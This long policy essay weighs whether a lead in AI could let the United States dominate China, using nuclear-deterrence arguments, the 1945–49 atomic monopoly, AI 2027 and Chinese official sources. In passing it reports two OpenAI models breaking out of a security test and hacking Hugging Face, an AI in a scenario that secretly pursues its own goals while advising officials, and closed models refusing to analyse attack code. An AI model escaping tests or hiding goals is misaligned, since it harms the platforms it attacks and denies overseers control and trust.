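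In this contest of nuclear risk-taking, the weaker side has its greatest advantage when the stronger side demands regime change. Fearon suggests that Kim Jong Un cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about removing him, and the same is presumably true of the Party's leaders. An American lead in AI would overcome this advantage only if it removed China's ability to retaliate or worked in ways that Beijing couldn't answer with a nuclear threat.

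### Cyberattack

Hacking is the use of an AI lead that needs the least new equipment. Anthropic expects a regime with a newly capable model to use it militarily in "weeks, not years". Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Firefox's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. That work was defensive, but a state with sole access to such a model could break into everyone else's systems while repairing its own.

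Aschenbrenner expected that superhuman hacking could shut down the armed forces of a country without superintelligence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also treats such a "wonder weapon" as possible. An attack on a nuclear power, though, would have to reach the systems that control its warheads. Fearon expects a worried state to isolate those systems more strictly from outside networks and to protect radio links with strong encryption and code tables printed on paper. An attacker would then need an insider or a tampered part, and finding either could take far longer than writing the malicious code.

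A break in communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the other side's weapons or overthrow its government before it recovered. Sabotaging the weapons themselves might do more lasting damage, as the Stuxnet worm did to Iran's uranium centrifuges.

*AI 2027* estimates how much damage a cyberwar of this kind would do. In its "slowdown" ending, American hacking and the precautions it forces on DeepCent slow Chinese AI research by 25% in December 2027. The reduction reaches 40% by February 2028, when hundreds of thousands of AI agents are looking for ways to disrupt China's main AI site. The site is so well guarded that their best targets are its chip deliveries, its power supply and its few human staff. DeepCent is harder to attack than most of China, partly because its AI is only slightly weaker than OpenBrain's. Even so, the scenario is poor evidence that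 superhuman hackers could easily topple a government, since in it they can't stop one research project.

The case for cyberattack is strongest in conventional war. Fearon accepts that if one side could clear every intruder from its own networks while disabling the other's sensors and communications, its forces would gain a large advantage, at least for a while. That might decide a battle over Taiwan, but it would not make an invasion of the mainland safe.

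### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A disarming first strike has to destroy nearly all of a country's nuclear weapons before that country can fire them. Missile silos don't move, so they are easier to target than submarines, missiles on trucks, aircraft already in the air and hidden stores of warheads. *AI 2027* imagines a few thousand undersea drones that find and follow enemy submarines, ready to attack together. Aschenbrenner expected better sensors to locate even the quietest submarines, and imagined millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slipping into enemy territory to sabotage nuclear forces.

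AI could plausibly help find launchers, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that it might track submarines by combining vast amounts of sensor data. But the attacker must also hit all the launchers at about the same time. If there are 100 launchers and each attack has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying all of them is only 37%. Even at 99.9% per launcher, there is about a 10% chance that at least one survives. Real failures wouldn't be independent, because a decoy that fooled one sensor would probably fool many.

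Fearon mainly argues that nobody could know these percentages. The operation would depend on thousands of steps working in sequence, and no one can rehearse it against the real enemy. Better AI could improve the simulations, but an attacker would have no data to show whether they were right. He draws on RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data may be computationally intractable and that a defender can use decoys to make the problem arbitrarily harder.

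A defender could also change where it keeps its weapons. Fearon notes that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces. Such moves take time and carry their own dangers. His conclusion is also limited to "well-postured" forces, and China's have long been smaller and easier to find than Russia's. A sudden American breakthrough could leave China exposed while it adapted.

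Using that breakthrough would still require factories to build thousands of undersea drones, vessels to launch them and time for them to reach their targets. In the "race" ending, the arms build-up lasts from 2028 into 2029 and China's own AI runs a similar programme, so the United States is never the only country with the new weapons.

### Missile defence

If a first strike missed a few weapons, missile defence might intercept them. A defence good enough to stop a full attack would remove the need for a first strike. Aschenbrenner thought robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. As evidence that technology can let defenders defeat a missile attack, he cited Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which defenders reportedly stopped 99% of some 300 missiles.

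With nuclear warheads the same result would be a catastrophe, because three out of 300 would get through. Fearon considers perfect defence even harder than a disarming strike, because attackers can add decoys, hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or warheads that travel part of the way in orbit. They can also attack without missiles. Russia, apparently worried about American defences, has been developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon adds that if smugglers can bring in huge volumes of drugs, a state might smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities in advance.

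A national missile shield would probably be the slowest military option to complete and the hardest to hide. Beijing would see factories, launch sites and tests long before the system worked. In *AI 2027*, new interceptors also face new missiles that are harder to intercept by 2029.

### Mass influence campaigns

An influence campaign needs no missiles, and its target might never prove who ran it. In *AI 2027*, the American model Safer-3 reports in February 2028 that with a nation's resources it could easily beat the CIA at mass influence, at lower cost and with less risk of discovery. It then offers the President several strategies, and he chooses to build up enough of an advantage to crush China militarily or destroy it "from the inside without firing a shot".

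In the scenario's appendix on persuasion, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aren't sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country. The persuasion that works in their story is closer to lobbying. Officials consult an AI every day, find its advice excellent and come to depend on it. An American AI would not be advising officials in Beijing. It would have to reach Chinese citizens or officials through media that the Party censors, and then get them to act together at great personal risk.

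Operators could launch a propaganda campaign within days, but nobody knows how long it would take to change enough minds, or whether it could. Fearon thinks it fanciful that an AI could quickly persuade large majorities to adopt one view. He expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division, as social media already has in democracies. Distrust can weaken a government without removing it, and whether it could bring down the Chinese government depends more on Chinese politics than on AI.

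Nuclear weapons give the least protection against this route. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a threat to retaliate loses force when the victim can't tell who attacked. Beijing could hardly threaten nuclear war over a rumour it couldn't trace. If a lead in AI did allow easy regime change, it would more likely be through covert influence combined with hacking than through a disarming strike, but that route is also the least tested.

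### Economic and industrial growth

A lead might also make one country so rich that the other could no longer compete. In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AIs convert existing factories to make robots, which then build better factories. In its "race" ending, production reaches a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. Even without trading with the human economy, the robot economy would double in about a year, compared with about 20 years for the human economy. As a rough check on the one-year estimate, *AI 2027* notes that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

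A short lead gives a state surprisingly little advantage under these assumptions. If both robot economies start at the same size and double every year, the one that starts three months earlier will stay about 19% larger. A two-year lead would make it four times as large, still far less than America's existing advantage over Russia. A larger gap requires faster doubling, or a leader that keeps growing faster than its rival.

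Tobias Sytsma of RAND examines when a lead in AI could let one economy dominate another in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). His model tracks the gaps between two economies in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, which generates experience and income, and the income pays for more hardware. The spread of technology to the follower and delays in investment counteract this feedback. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, the gap either closes or, once the feedback passes a threshold, grows into extreme economic dominance.

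In Sytsma's model, wide deployment of AI and reinvestment can be enough for one state to become dominant, even without an intelligence explosion. In that case, the follower can delay or avoid falling behind for good if it acts early. Once an intelligence explosion drives the gap, intervention generally achieves little. A government that accepted this model would have reason to act while the gap was still small. But Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and does what its owners want, and he models economic competition rather than conquest. If Fearon is right, even a state with an enormous economy can't safely invade a nuclear state.

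Broader frameworks treat growth as one source of power among several. RAND's eight futures and CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, both allow that AGI could weaken the United States as well as strengthen it. *AI and International Security*, by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), adds another source of power, a state's ability to understand and adapt to change. In all these frameworks, a country could have the best model and still use it badly. Anthropic makes a similar point, warning that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster across its economy and security forces.

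### Could superhuman research outrun these limits?

A common objection to the routes that need hardware is that armies and factories change slowly. Fearon writes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs production lines, thousands of small decisions and then more decisions about how to use it. Mueller expects militaries and economies to need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also argues that the military advantages of being first are easy to overstate. The objection is compatible with Anthropic's "weeks, not years" if an army is loading new software onto drones it already has, but new submarine-hunting fleets would take longer.

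Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that superintelligence would speed up the building as well as the research. They model this on the conversion of American industry in the Second World War, but about five times faster. AIs would direct each worker by phone or headset and call every supplier at once. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, which they cite as a hint that this is possible but take "with a massive grain of salt". Aschenbrenner adds that a billion superintelligent scientists could achieve enough without any godlike inventions.

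This is a good reply to the objection about procurement if AI can manage factories that well, but it doesn't address missing information. If a general picks a plan of attack by tossing a coin in a private room, an AI can't work out the result beforehand, however intelligent it is. A defender can hide weapons, build decoys and cut cables with today's technology, so it doesn't need to match the leader's AI to make an attack risky. A fast leader could still gain a temporary advantage each time it fields a new weapon, until its rival adjusts.

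Espionage would shorten that window. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some analysts expect it to make any advantage short-lived. Hacking is the fastest way to use a lead, but it is also the advantage most easily lost through theft. A stolen model would give the thief much of the leader's hacking ability as soon as it was running on enough chips, whereas a thief with a stolen drone design would still need a factory.

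Nobody can rule out an invention that overturns all this, and Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. He objects to arguing from such possibilities because they can justify any policy, including the immediate destruction of all AI research. The Lawfare article on the AGI race argues that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner won't rule the world, and if it doesn't, everyone is in grave danger whoever wins. Beijing might act on the fear alone, since, as Rendall and colleagues observe, even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

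### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The United States has been the only country with a revolutionary weapon once before. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, so the American lead lasted four years, twice as long as the longest lead Anthropic projects for AI.

The United States hoped the atomic bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected it to strengthen his negotiating position on Eastern Europe at the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing, and the meeting ended without agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy and America would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union refused.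 Communists took full power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. President Truman responded by sending B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones he sent couldn't carry atomic weapons. The blockade lasted another ten months, while an airlift kept the city supplied.

The US nuclear monopoly did bring some benefits. The bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians dispute how much, and it probably reassured Western Europeans, who faced a much larger Soviet army. It may also have kept Soviet forces from shooting at the Berlin airlift. Its value as a deterrent is hard to judge because there is little sign that Stalin meant to invade Western Europe. But the monopoly did not reverse Soviet control of any country in Eastern Europe, let alone threaten Stalin's rule at home.

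One reason was that the United States had produced few bombs. It had about 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None was ready for use. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. By 1949 the arsenal was larger, and a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. The committee still didn't expect the Soviet Union to surrender or its leaders to lose control of the population, and thought the bombing might rally people behind those leaders.

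Espionage also helped the Soviet Union catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American bomb project, passed its secrets to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The United States badly overestimated its lead. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for it.

In one respect, the comparison is too favorable to the AI scenarios. Coercing Beijing should be harder than coercing Moscow was, because China can already retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas Stalin had none until the American monopoly ended. Washington also never tested the limits of its advantage. Some Americans argued for preventive war, but no president issued an ultimatum, so we can't tell from the historical record what one would have achieved.

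Other differences between AI and the atomic bomb make the scenarios more plausible. Owning atomic bombs did little to help American scientists invent the next weapon, while a lead in AI is supposed to speed up all further research. The bomb was also so destructive that a threat to use it in a dispute over Poland or Czechoslovakia was hard to believe. AI would offer smaller and less visible ways to do harm, such as disabling a power grid or leaking an official's secrets, and a government might be willing to use them.

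## When China's leaders would recognise a race and join it

An AI lead is harder for a rival government to recognise than the American atomic bomb was after Hiroshima, which left Moscow in no doubt that the bomb existed or what it could do. A company can keep its best model inside its own data centres for months, so a foreign government has to use released products, leaks and spies' reports to judge how far behind it is. It also has to decide whether being behind matters. China's rulers can respond only to the lead they perceive, so any forecast of their response needs to include when they perceive it.

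*AI 2027* has China's leaders join the race in mid-2026, in a chapter titled "China Wakes Up". Hawks in the Party convince the General Secretary that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he orders a year-long merger of Chinese AI research. Companies first share ideas, then trained models, and eventually their best researchers work in one collective led by DeepCent. Most new chips go to a secure zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, where the researchers will later live. The intelligence agencies work on stealing OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to end the West's advantage in chips.

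### Scoring the awakening

The chapter makes six claims that events could confirm or refute, at least in principle.

| Claim about mid-2026 | What outsiders knew by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The General Secretary makes AI a top priority | Xi had done so by April 2025 | Right, but at least a year late |
| The race to AGI is what moves him | Official texts stress industry, self-reliance and control far more than AGI | Mostly wrong so far |
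| The state starts merging AI companies | The leading developers still compete with one another | Wrong |
| One project gets almost half of China's AI compute, and one site gets over 80% of new chips | No known site has more than a small fraction of the chips this would take | Almost certainly wrong |
| Intelligence agencies step up plans to steal American model weights | Chinese developers copied American models' answers in bulk, but there was no confirmed theft of weights | Unresolved |
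| Party members discuss attacking Taiwan over chips | Any such talks would be secret | Uncheckable |

Xi was paying attention to AI long before mid-2026. Yu (2026) writes in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article for the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, that Xi has twice chaired Politburo study sessions on AI. The second took place in April 2025, three weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI*. One of them, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said China's leaders care about AI far more than any other technology.

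The state has not merged China's AI companies. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* covers a January summit in Beijing where leaders and top researchers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke for rival companies. Zhipu had just sold shares to the public, and in May DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met investors privately. Investors would have little reason to put money into companies that the state was about to merge. A merger would also fit poorly with official doctrine. In *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳*, an essay in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, Chen and Li (2026) say the market should play the decisive role in choosing technical approaches and allocating resources.

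Beijing could be hiding a national project, but one as large as the project in *AI 2027* would be hard to hide. Half of the compute that the scenario gives China in mid-2026 equals 1.5 million H100s, about 18 times the capacity of the data centre at Horinger. The project would also have to absorb well-known researchers and publicly traded companies.

The evidence for and against the scenario's forecast of theft is weaker. The scenario dates the theft to February 2027, so only the planning would happen in 2026, and outsiders can't observe that. Distillation shows that Chinese developers want American models' capabilities, but collecting a model's answers is far easier than copying several terabytes of weights from a guarded server. In the scenario, the spies hesitate because they expect only one chance to steal the weights.

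The signals that were supposed to alert Beijing came earlier and were stronger than in the scenario, where AI is only fifth on the White House's list of priorities until February 2027. According to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), President Trump declared in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". China's leaders knew all this and still left their AI companies separate. This weakens one possible defence of the chapter, that it is early rather than wrong because its writers thought the whole story would probably run somewhat later than 2027. The assumption that Beijing would notice the race is therefore less doubtful than the assumption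 that noticing it would lead to nationalisation.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes how Beijing might react to models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. In one of its hypothetical futures, regulators who already screen models for political content start testing their hacking abilities too. In another, developers share their strongest models with ministries and large companies before releasing them. Both responses are milder than merging developers, but still give the state control over dangerous models.

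### Factories, robots and open models

Many China specialists think Beijing has been pursuing a different goal. Its main AI policy, "AI+", aims to spread the technology through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets measure use, so China could meet them with models months behind America's. Sheehan says people in the United States treat each new result as evidence about how close AGI is, whereas China's leaders don't interpret new evidence that way.

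Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference to Beijing's preference for other kinds of progress and to its industry's lack of means to compete directly. Kahl likewise argued in January 2026 that the two countries are on separate paths. Robotics is the clearest example. The 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai displayed 25 humanoid robots. The 2026 conference included more than 200 companies working on AI with a physical body, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026).

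Yang (2026) makes the fullest official case for this strategy in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an essay in a Party theory magazine. He describes AI as a tool with no consciousness or moral responsibility, and warns that treating it as a mysterious new life form could cause strategic misjudgement. He lists China's strengths as electricity, a complete industrial base, millions of factories to test AI in, data, and a state that can concentrate resources. He also admits that foreigners still control the supply of high-end training chips, and that Chinese researchers have been better at improving other people's ideas than at finding new ones. He argues that China should let industrial demand drive innovation and stop imitating the West's reliance on ever more chips and power.

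Open models are another part of the strategy. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meng (2026), in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, a comment in *People's Daily*, presents openness as good for poorer countries and, citing the clean-up, for safety. Safety restrictions kept several closed models from analysing the attack code, so Hugging Face's engineers used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that they could run on their own machines. The open release of such models is also strong evidence against the scenario's version of China, because a government that thought its best model could decide the world's balance of power would be unlikely to let the developer give it away.

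AI+ also uses chips that a national project would need. Chinese users' daily consumption of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. Chips that are serving those users can't be used to train a frontier model at the same time. To concentrate compute as the General Secretary does in *AI 2027*, Xi would have to take chips away from AI+, the policy he has promoted most.

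This preference could change if China's circumstances did. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to come through contact with the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect a sudden explosion driven by software. She suggests that people in each country imagine a future that suits its existing strengths, since China has robot suppliers but too few chips, and the United States has chips but too few robot suppliers. If so, China might become more interested in the software route if it had plenty of chips.

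The shortage also makes China's low spending hard to interpret. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, estimates in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that the United States spends over $1 trillion a year on AI while China spends $50–80 billion. The gap could mean that China isn't racing, but companies that can't buy the best chips will spend less however much they want to win.

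### Where the story of a race comes from

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than those who say China is running a different race. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance has been created and promoted almost entirely by American-linked actors. Some of them believe it, and others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public and benefit from policies that treat China as a rival.

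Plenty of American material supports him. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI first. Beall (2025) told Congress the following June that a race to superintelligence was under way, though he described it mainly as a race between humanity and its creation. Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't obviously talk or act as if it were trying to get there first, "at any rate in public", and that neither country yet shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They also think Washington has raced inconsistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

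Even if Americans were the first to describe a race, China could have joined it later, and some Chinese official language now sounds competitive. Chen and Li write that AI is increasingly "winner takes all", that a country even one step behind may lose the initiative, and that China should seize the high ground at the frontier. But the advantage they describe is commercial, because developers and customers find it hard to leave once they have built their work around one country's models and tools. A government worried about this would subsidise its companies and give away their models to win users, as China is doing. It would have no particular reason to fear that a three-month American lead could bring it down.

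Some influential Chinese writers doubt that the American effort will pay off. The political economist Di Dongsheng expects America's AI bubble to burst, according to the introduction to Di in *China's AI Strategy*. Responding to Trump's renaming order, the scholar Jiang Yuhao said that huge investment in AI had barely raised productivity outside the technology sector, ChinaTechNews reported. A leader who accepted such arguments could believe that the United States was wasting its money even as its lead grew.

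### Signs that Beijing's view is changing

Chinese developers are more interested in AGI than their government's policies suggest. Zhipu's chief executive says in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* that AGI has been the company's goal since its founding. Alibaba publicly embraced AGI and superintelligence in 2025, according to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). A leaked transcript of DeepSeek's investor meeting shows that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, is also committed to AGI.

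Some of these companies also want AI to improve itself, which is the first step towards an intelligence explosion. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu hopes its next model will be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Zhipu's chief executive, for example, considers it reasonable to call an AI an AGI once it matches the average person across a wide range of abilities. An AI like that could transform an economy without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

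Companies can also want AGI without wanting to reach it first. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that he takes Chinese companies' talk of AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people do. But he said they see themselves as fast followers and expect to reuse what American companies learn about making powerful AI safe. If so, DeepCent's real counterparts may be comfortable staying a few months behind.

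The government's language has also changed. In 2017 Beijing's term for AGI could mean general-purpose AI. The Five-Year Plan of 2026 distinguishes AGI from large general-purpose models, and ChinaTalk concludes that readers can no longer safely assume the older, looser meaning. The Wire China likewise calls it a misconception that Beijing's focus on deployment means it doesn't take AGI seriously. A state can pursue both, and AI+ would give it customers, data and revenue for frontier research. Still, changing the wording of a Five-Year Plan is a much smaller step than ordering companies to merge.

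Most official statements about danger came after the Hugging Face incident. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that covers the Earth in paper clips, and said more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. Zhong blamed the incident on America's lax attitude to safety, and firmly rejected giving up AI development. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the risks of AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, reports that he put threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence campaigns, first and cyberattacks second. He didn't mention human extinction. In *AI 2027* the spies are among the first to grasp what AGI means for China, but Chen, who heads the country's main civilian spy agency, seemed more worried, at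 least in print, about what people might do with the AI they already have.

The Party's Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, and officials across the country read it for guidance. On 16 November 2026 it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs cites, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

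Chinese readers disagree about what the journal meant by 智能爆发, which could also mean a "burst" of intelligence. Some prefer this looser reading, which is plausible because Chinese writers use the same word for booming markets. CCID's *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026), a forecast by a state think tank, uses it for the growth of China's AI industry. On this reading, the article is about a surge of progress and not necessarily about AI that rapidly improves itself, but it warns about human survival on either reading.

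The *Qiushi* article's authority is also uncertain. It may express the journal's own view rather than a new policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down. If the leadership had adopted a new line, other Party outlets would probably have repeated it. Two weeks later, in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a *People's Daily* essay on keeping AI under control, Zhang Hongshi (2026) mentioned loss of control only as one risk among several. He proposed monitoring, audits and human backup for high-risk systems, and didn't mention an intelligence explosion. The timing suggests another possible motive for publishing the *Qiushi* article, which came out three days before Xi met Trump. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on joint guardrails for AI.

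The *Qiushi* article described a danger to everyone, not a prize for whoever gets there first. In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary joins the race in 2026 and fears the AIs themselves only in late 2027. Real Chinese officials seem to be taking these steps in the opposite order. A leader who fears an intelligence explosion might try to stop it or control it before anyone else does, and the *Qiushi* article doesn't commit Xi to either.

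### What Chinese readers learned of the scenario

Chinese people had little chance to find out what *AI 2027* predicted about their government. The study of its early Chinese-language coverage analysed nine pieces, mostly from the first four days after publication: one news article that ran on two mainstream sites, a thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, two videos and five blog or social media posts. The news article printed a timeline of the scenario with every reference to China removed, including the chip shortage at the start, the theft in the middle and the coup at the end.

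Other writers cut less. One video covered most of the early events in China but skipped the protests of 2030. Another was an interview with two of the forecasters that ended before they reached the race with China. The most complete retelling was labelled science fiction, which may have protected its author, but it had 24 views two weeks later. Only one of the bloggers discussed China's failure to catch up in any detail, and he may not live in China.

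The Zhihu thread reached far more people, with about 155,000 views. Many contributors seem to have read the English original, and they complained of bias against China or dismissed it as half science fiction. A few wanted Beijing to take a harder line against the United States. One blogger asked, on reaching the chapter on mid-2026, whether China hadn't woken up ahead of schedule.

Nine pieces from one week can't show what Chinese people in general thought, and they are even weaker evidence of the leadership's views, since it has its own translators and briefings. The researchers suggested watching censorship for signs that Beijing had come to see AGI as a security matter. It might block foreign forecasts more consistently, control domestic debate more tightly, or issue approved messages about China's AI ambitions. Something like these approved messages had appeared by the summer of 2026.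 In July Xi compared AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily, and *Qiushi*'s website repeated the image within two days in *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026). Commentators in *People's Daily* followed in August. The approved message, however, was about balancing growth with safety, not about beating the United States to AGI.

### Too late or too early

Beijing's timing matters a great deal in *AI 2027* because the merger takes about a year. If the General Secretary had begun it in mid-2027 instead of mid-2026, it would have finished in mid-2028, long after the American vote on Agent-4. Until then, China's best developer would have relied largely on its own chips. If DeepCent's share of world compute had been as small as DeepSeek's 1%, it would have had a twentieth of OpenBrain's compute in August 2027 instead of half.

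A government that starts late is also left with more dangerous options. Building chip factories takes years and pooling compute takes months, but hacking, threats and military action take much less time, and so might an offer to negotiate. A government that discovers an American lead only in the middle of an intelligence explosion may be too late to catch up by methods that harm nobody, and have only sabotage, force or an unfavourable deal left. On the other hand, leaders who never believe in superintelligence have no reason to fight over it. Rendall and colleagues think such disbelief lowers the risk of a preventive attack, though it also makes governments slower to notice AI that is escaping human control.

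Acting too early on the belief that a race is under way can start one. Suppose Washington says that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all others, and cuts off China's chips to make sure America wins. Beijing then has reason to conclude that America intends to dominate China, so it moves money and chips into frontier research and keeps the results secret. American officials point to the secrecy as proof that China was racing all along. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, the American story may persuade its leaders that they have to.

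There are early signs of this among Chinese engineers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) translates part of a widely shared blog post that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, published in September 2026. Liu expected AI to match him within a year at the specialised programming he loves. He kept working on it because other companies would build it if he stopped, and he felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also argued that everyone should have cheap access to the best AI, and he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Liu's arms race is mostly between companies, and one engineer's blog is weak evidence about the Politburo. But his distrust of American companies gives him a reason to keep racing even without orders from Beijing.

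American rhetoric is probably not the main cause, though. Washington began cutting off China's access to advanced chips in 2022, before most of the public talk about superintelligence, and that would have pushed China towards self-reliance whatever Americans said about a race. Yang argues that outside pressure tends to spur innovation. If Beijing is responding mainly to American policy, calmer talk about AI would help less than Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument implies.

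China's leaders may still have time to change their minds. Plan A assumes that, without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030. If it does, Xi could wait until 2028 to start a year-long merger and still finish in time, although Chinese developers would lose any extra progress they could have made by pooling chips sooner. The absence of a national project in December 2026 is therefore weak evidence of whether China will have one when it would matter most.

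## Whether a China that is behind would negotiate

Chinese leaders who concluded they were losing could ask for a deal instead of trying to catch up. Three of the scenarios assume they would be willing. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the General Secretary offers large concessions for a pause, and Washington refuses because it is winning. Anthropic argues in *2028* that a large American lead would make China more likely to cooperate on AI safety. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, both governments accept a verified limit on AI while China is still behind.

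*AI 2027* and Anthropic's paper largely agree that weakness would make China willing to negotiate, but they disagree about the United States. Anthropic's argument works only if the United States still wants cooperation once it is far ahead. That is possible, because a long lead makes it easier to be cautious. If OpenBrain stopped work with a three-month lead, DeepCent would catch up in three months, whereas a lead of 12 to 24 months would leave time for considerable safety research. But American companies would have to give up part of their lead to do that research, and Anthropic's paper is mostly about how to make the lead longer.

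### What each side could promise

A hypothetical example shows why a leader might refuse a deal. Suppose two states are racing for something worth 100, and the leader will get 90 and the follower 10 if they race to the end. Now add a 10% chance that the race ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing is then worth 81 to the leader and 9 to the follower. Stopping would avoid the expected loss of 10, so both would be better off with any deal that gives the leader between 81 and 91 and the follower the rest. But if the leader sees no risk of disaster, it sees no loss from racing and has no reason to stop.

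Beijing's fear is therefore not enough to produce a deal, because Washington must also think the race is dangerous or harmful in some other way. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo has already made the danger public, but the American officials who reject the pause depend on advice from an AI that secretly has its own goals, so their refusal is weak evidence of what better-informed officials would do.

Even when both sides would gain from a deal, neither can credibly promise not to exploit a stronger position later, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Suppose China could hold out for 30 of the 100 today, because its AI is still close behind, but for only 10 next year. If it signs for 30 and slows its own project while American AI keeps improving, Washington can reopen the terms a year later, when China can no longer insist on more than 10. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would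 hesitate to sign unless the deal also stopped the American advantage from growing. American leaders would worry that China might catch up in secret during the pause and then abandon the deal. The follower therefore does best to bargain early, while it still has leverage, but the leader often does best to wait.

Inspectors can expose secret work, but a government can still openly leave a deal once it would benefit from leaving. A lasting deal has to keep the balance of power from shifting far enough to make leaving worthwhile.

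### How Plan A is supposed to work

The AI Futures Project builds its plan around counting chips. Each government declares its stock, keeps nearly all of it in audited data centres called "whitesites", and admits the other side's inspectors. Developers must also make their research public so that outsiders can see how they train their models. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* lists the plan's requirements as chip tracking, data-centre monitoring, controls on training runs, audit rights and a way to enforce the treaty. The plan depends on the assumption that the most dangerous AI progress needs large data centres and scarce chips.

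Under the deal, AI still advances, but more slowly. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief summary of the scenario, describes rapid growth in AI in the early 2030s and then a halt in the mid-2030s, when models are as capable as human geniuses. Researchers use the halt to work on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Companies then deploy millions of these models, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

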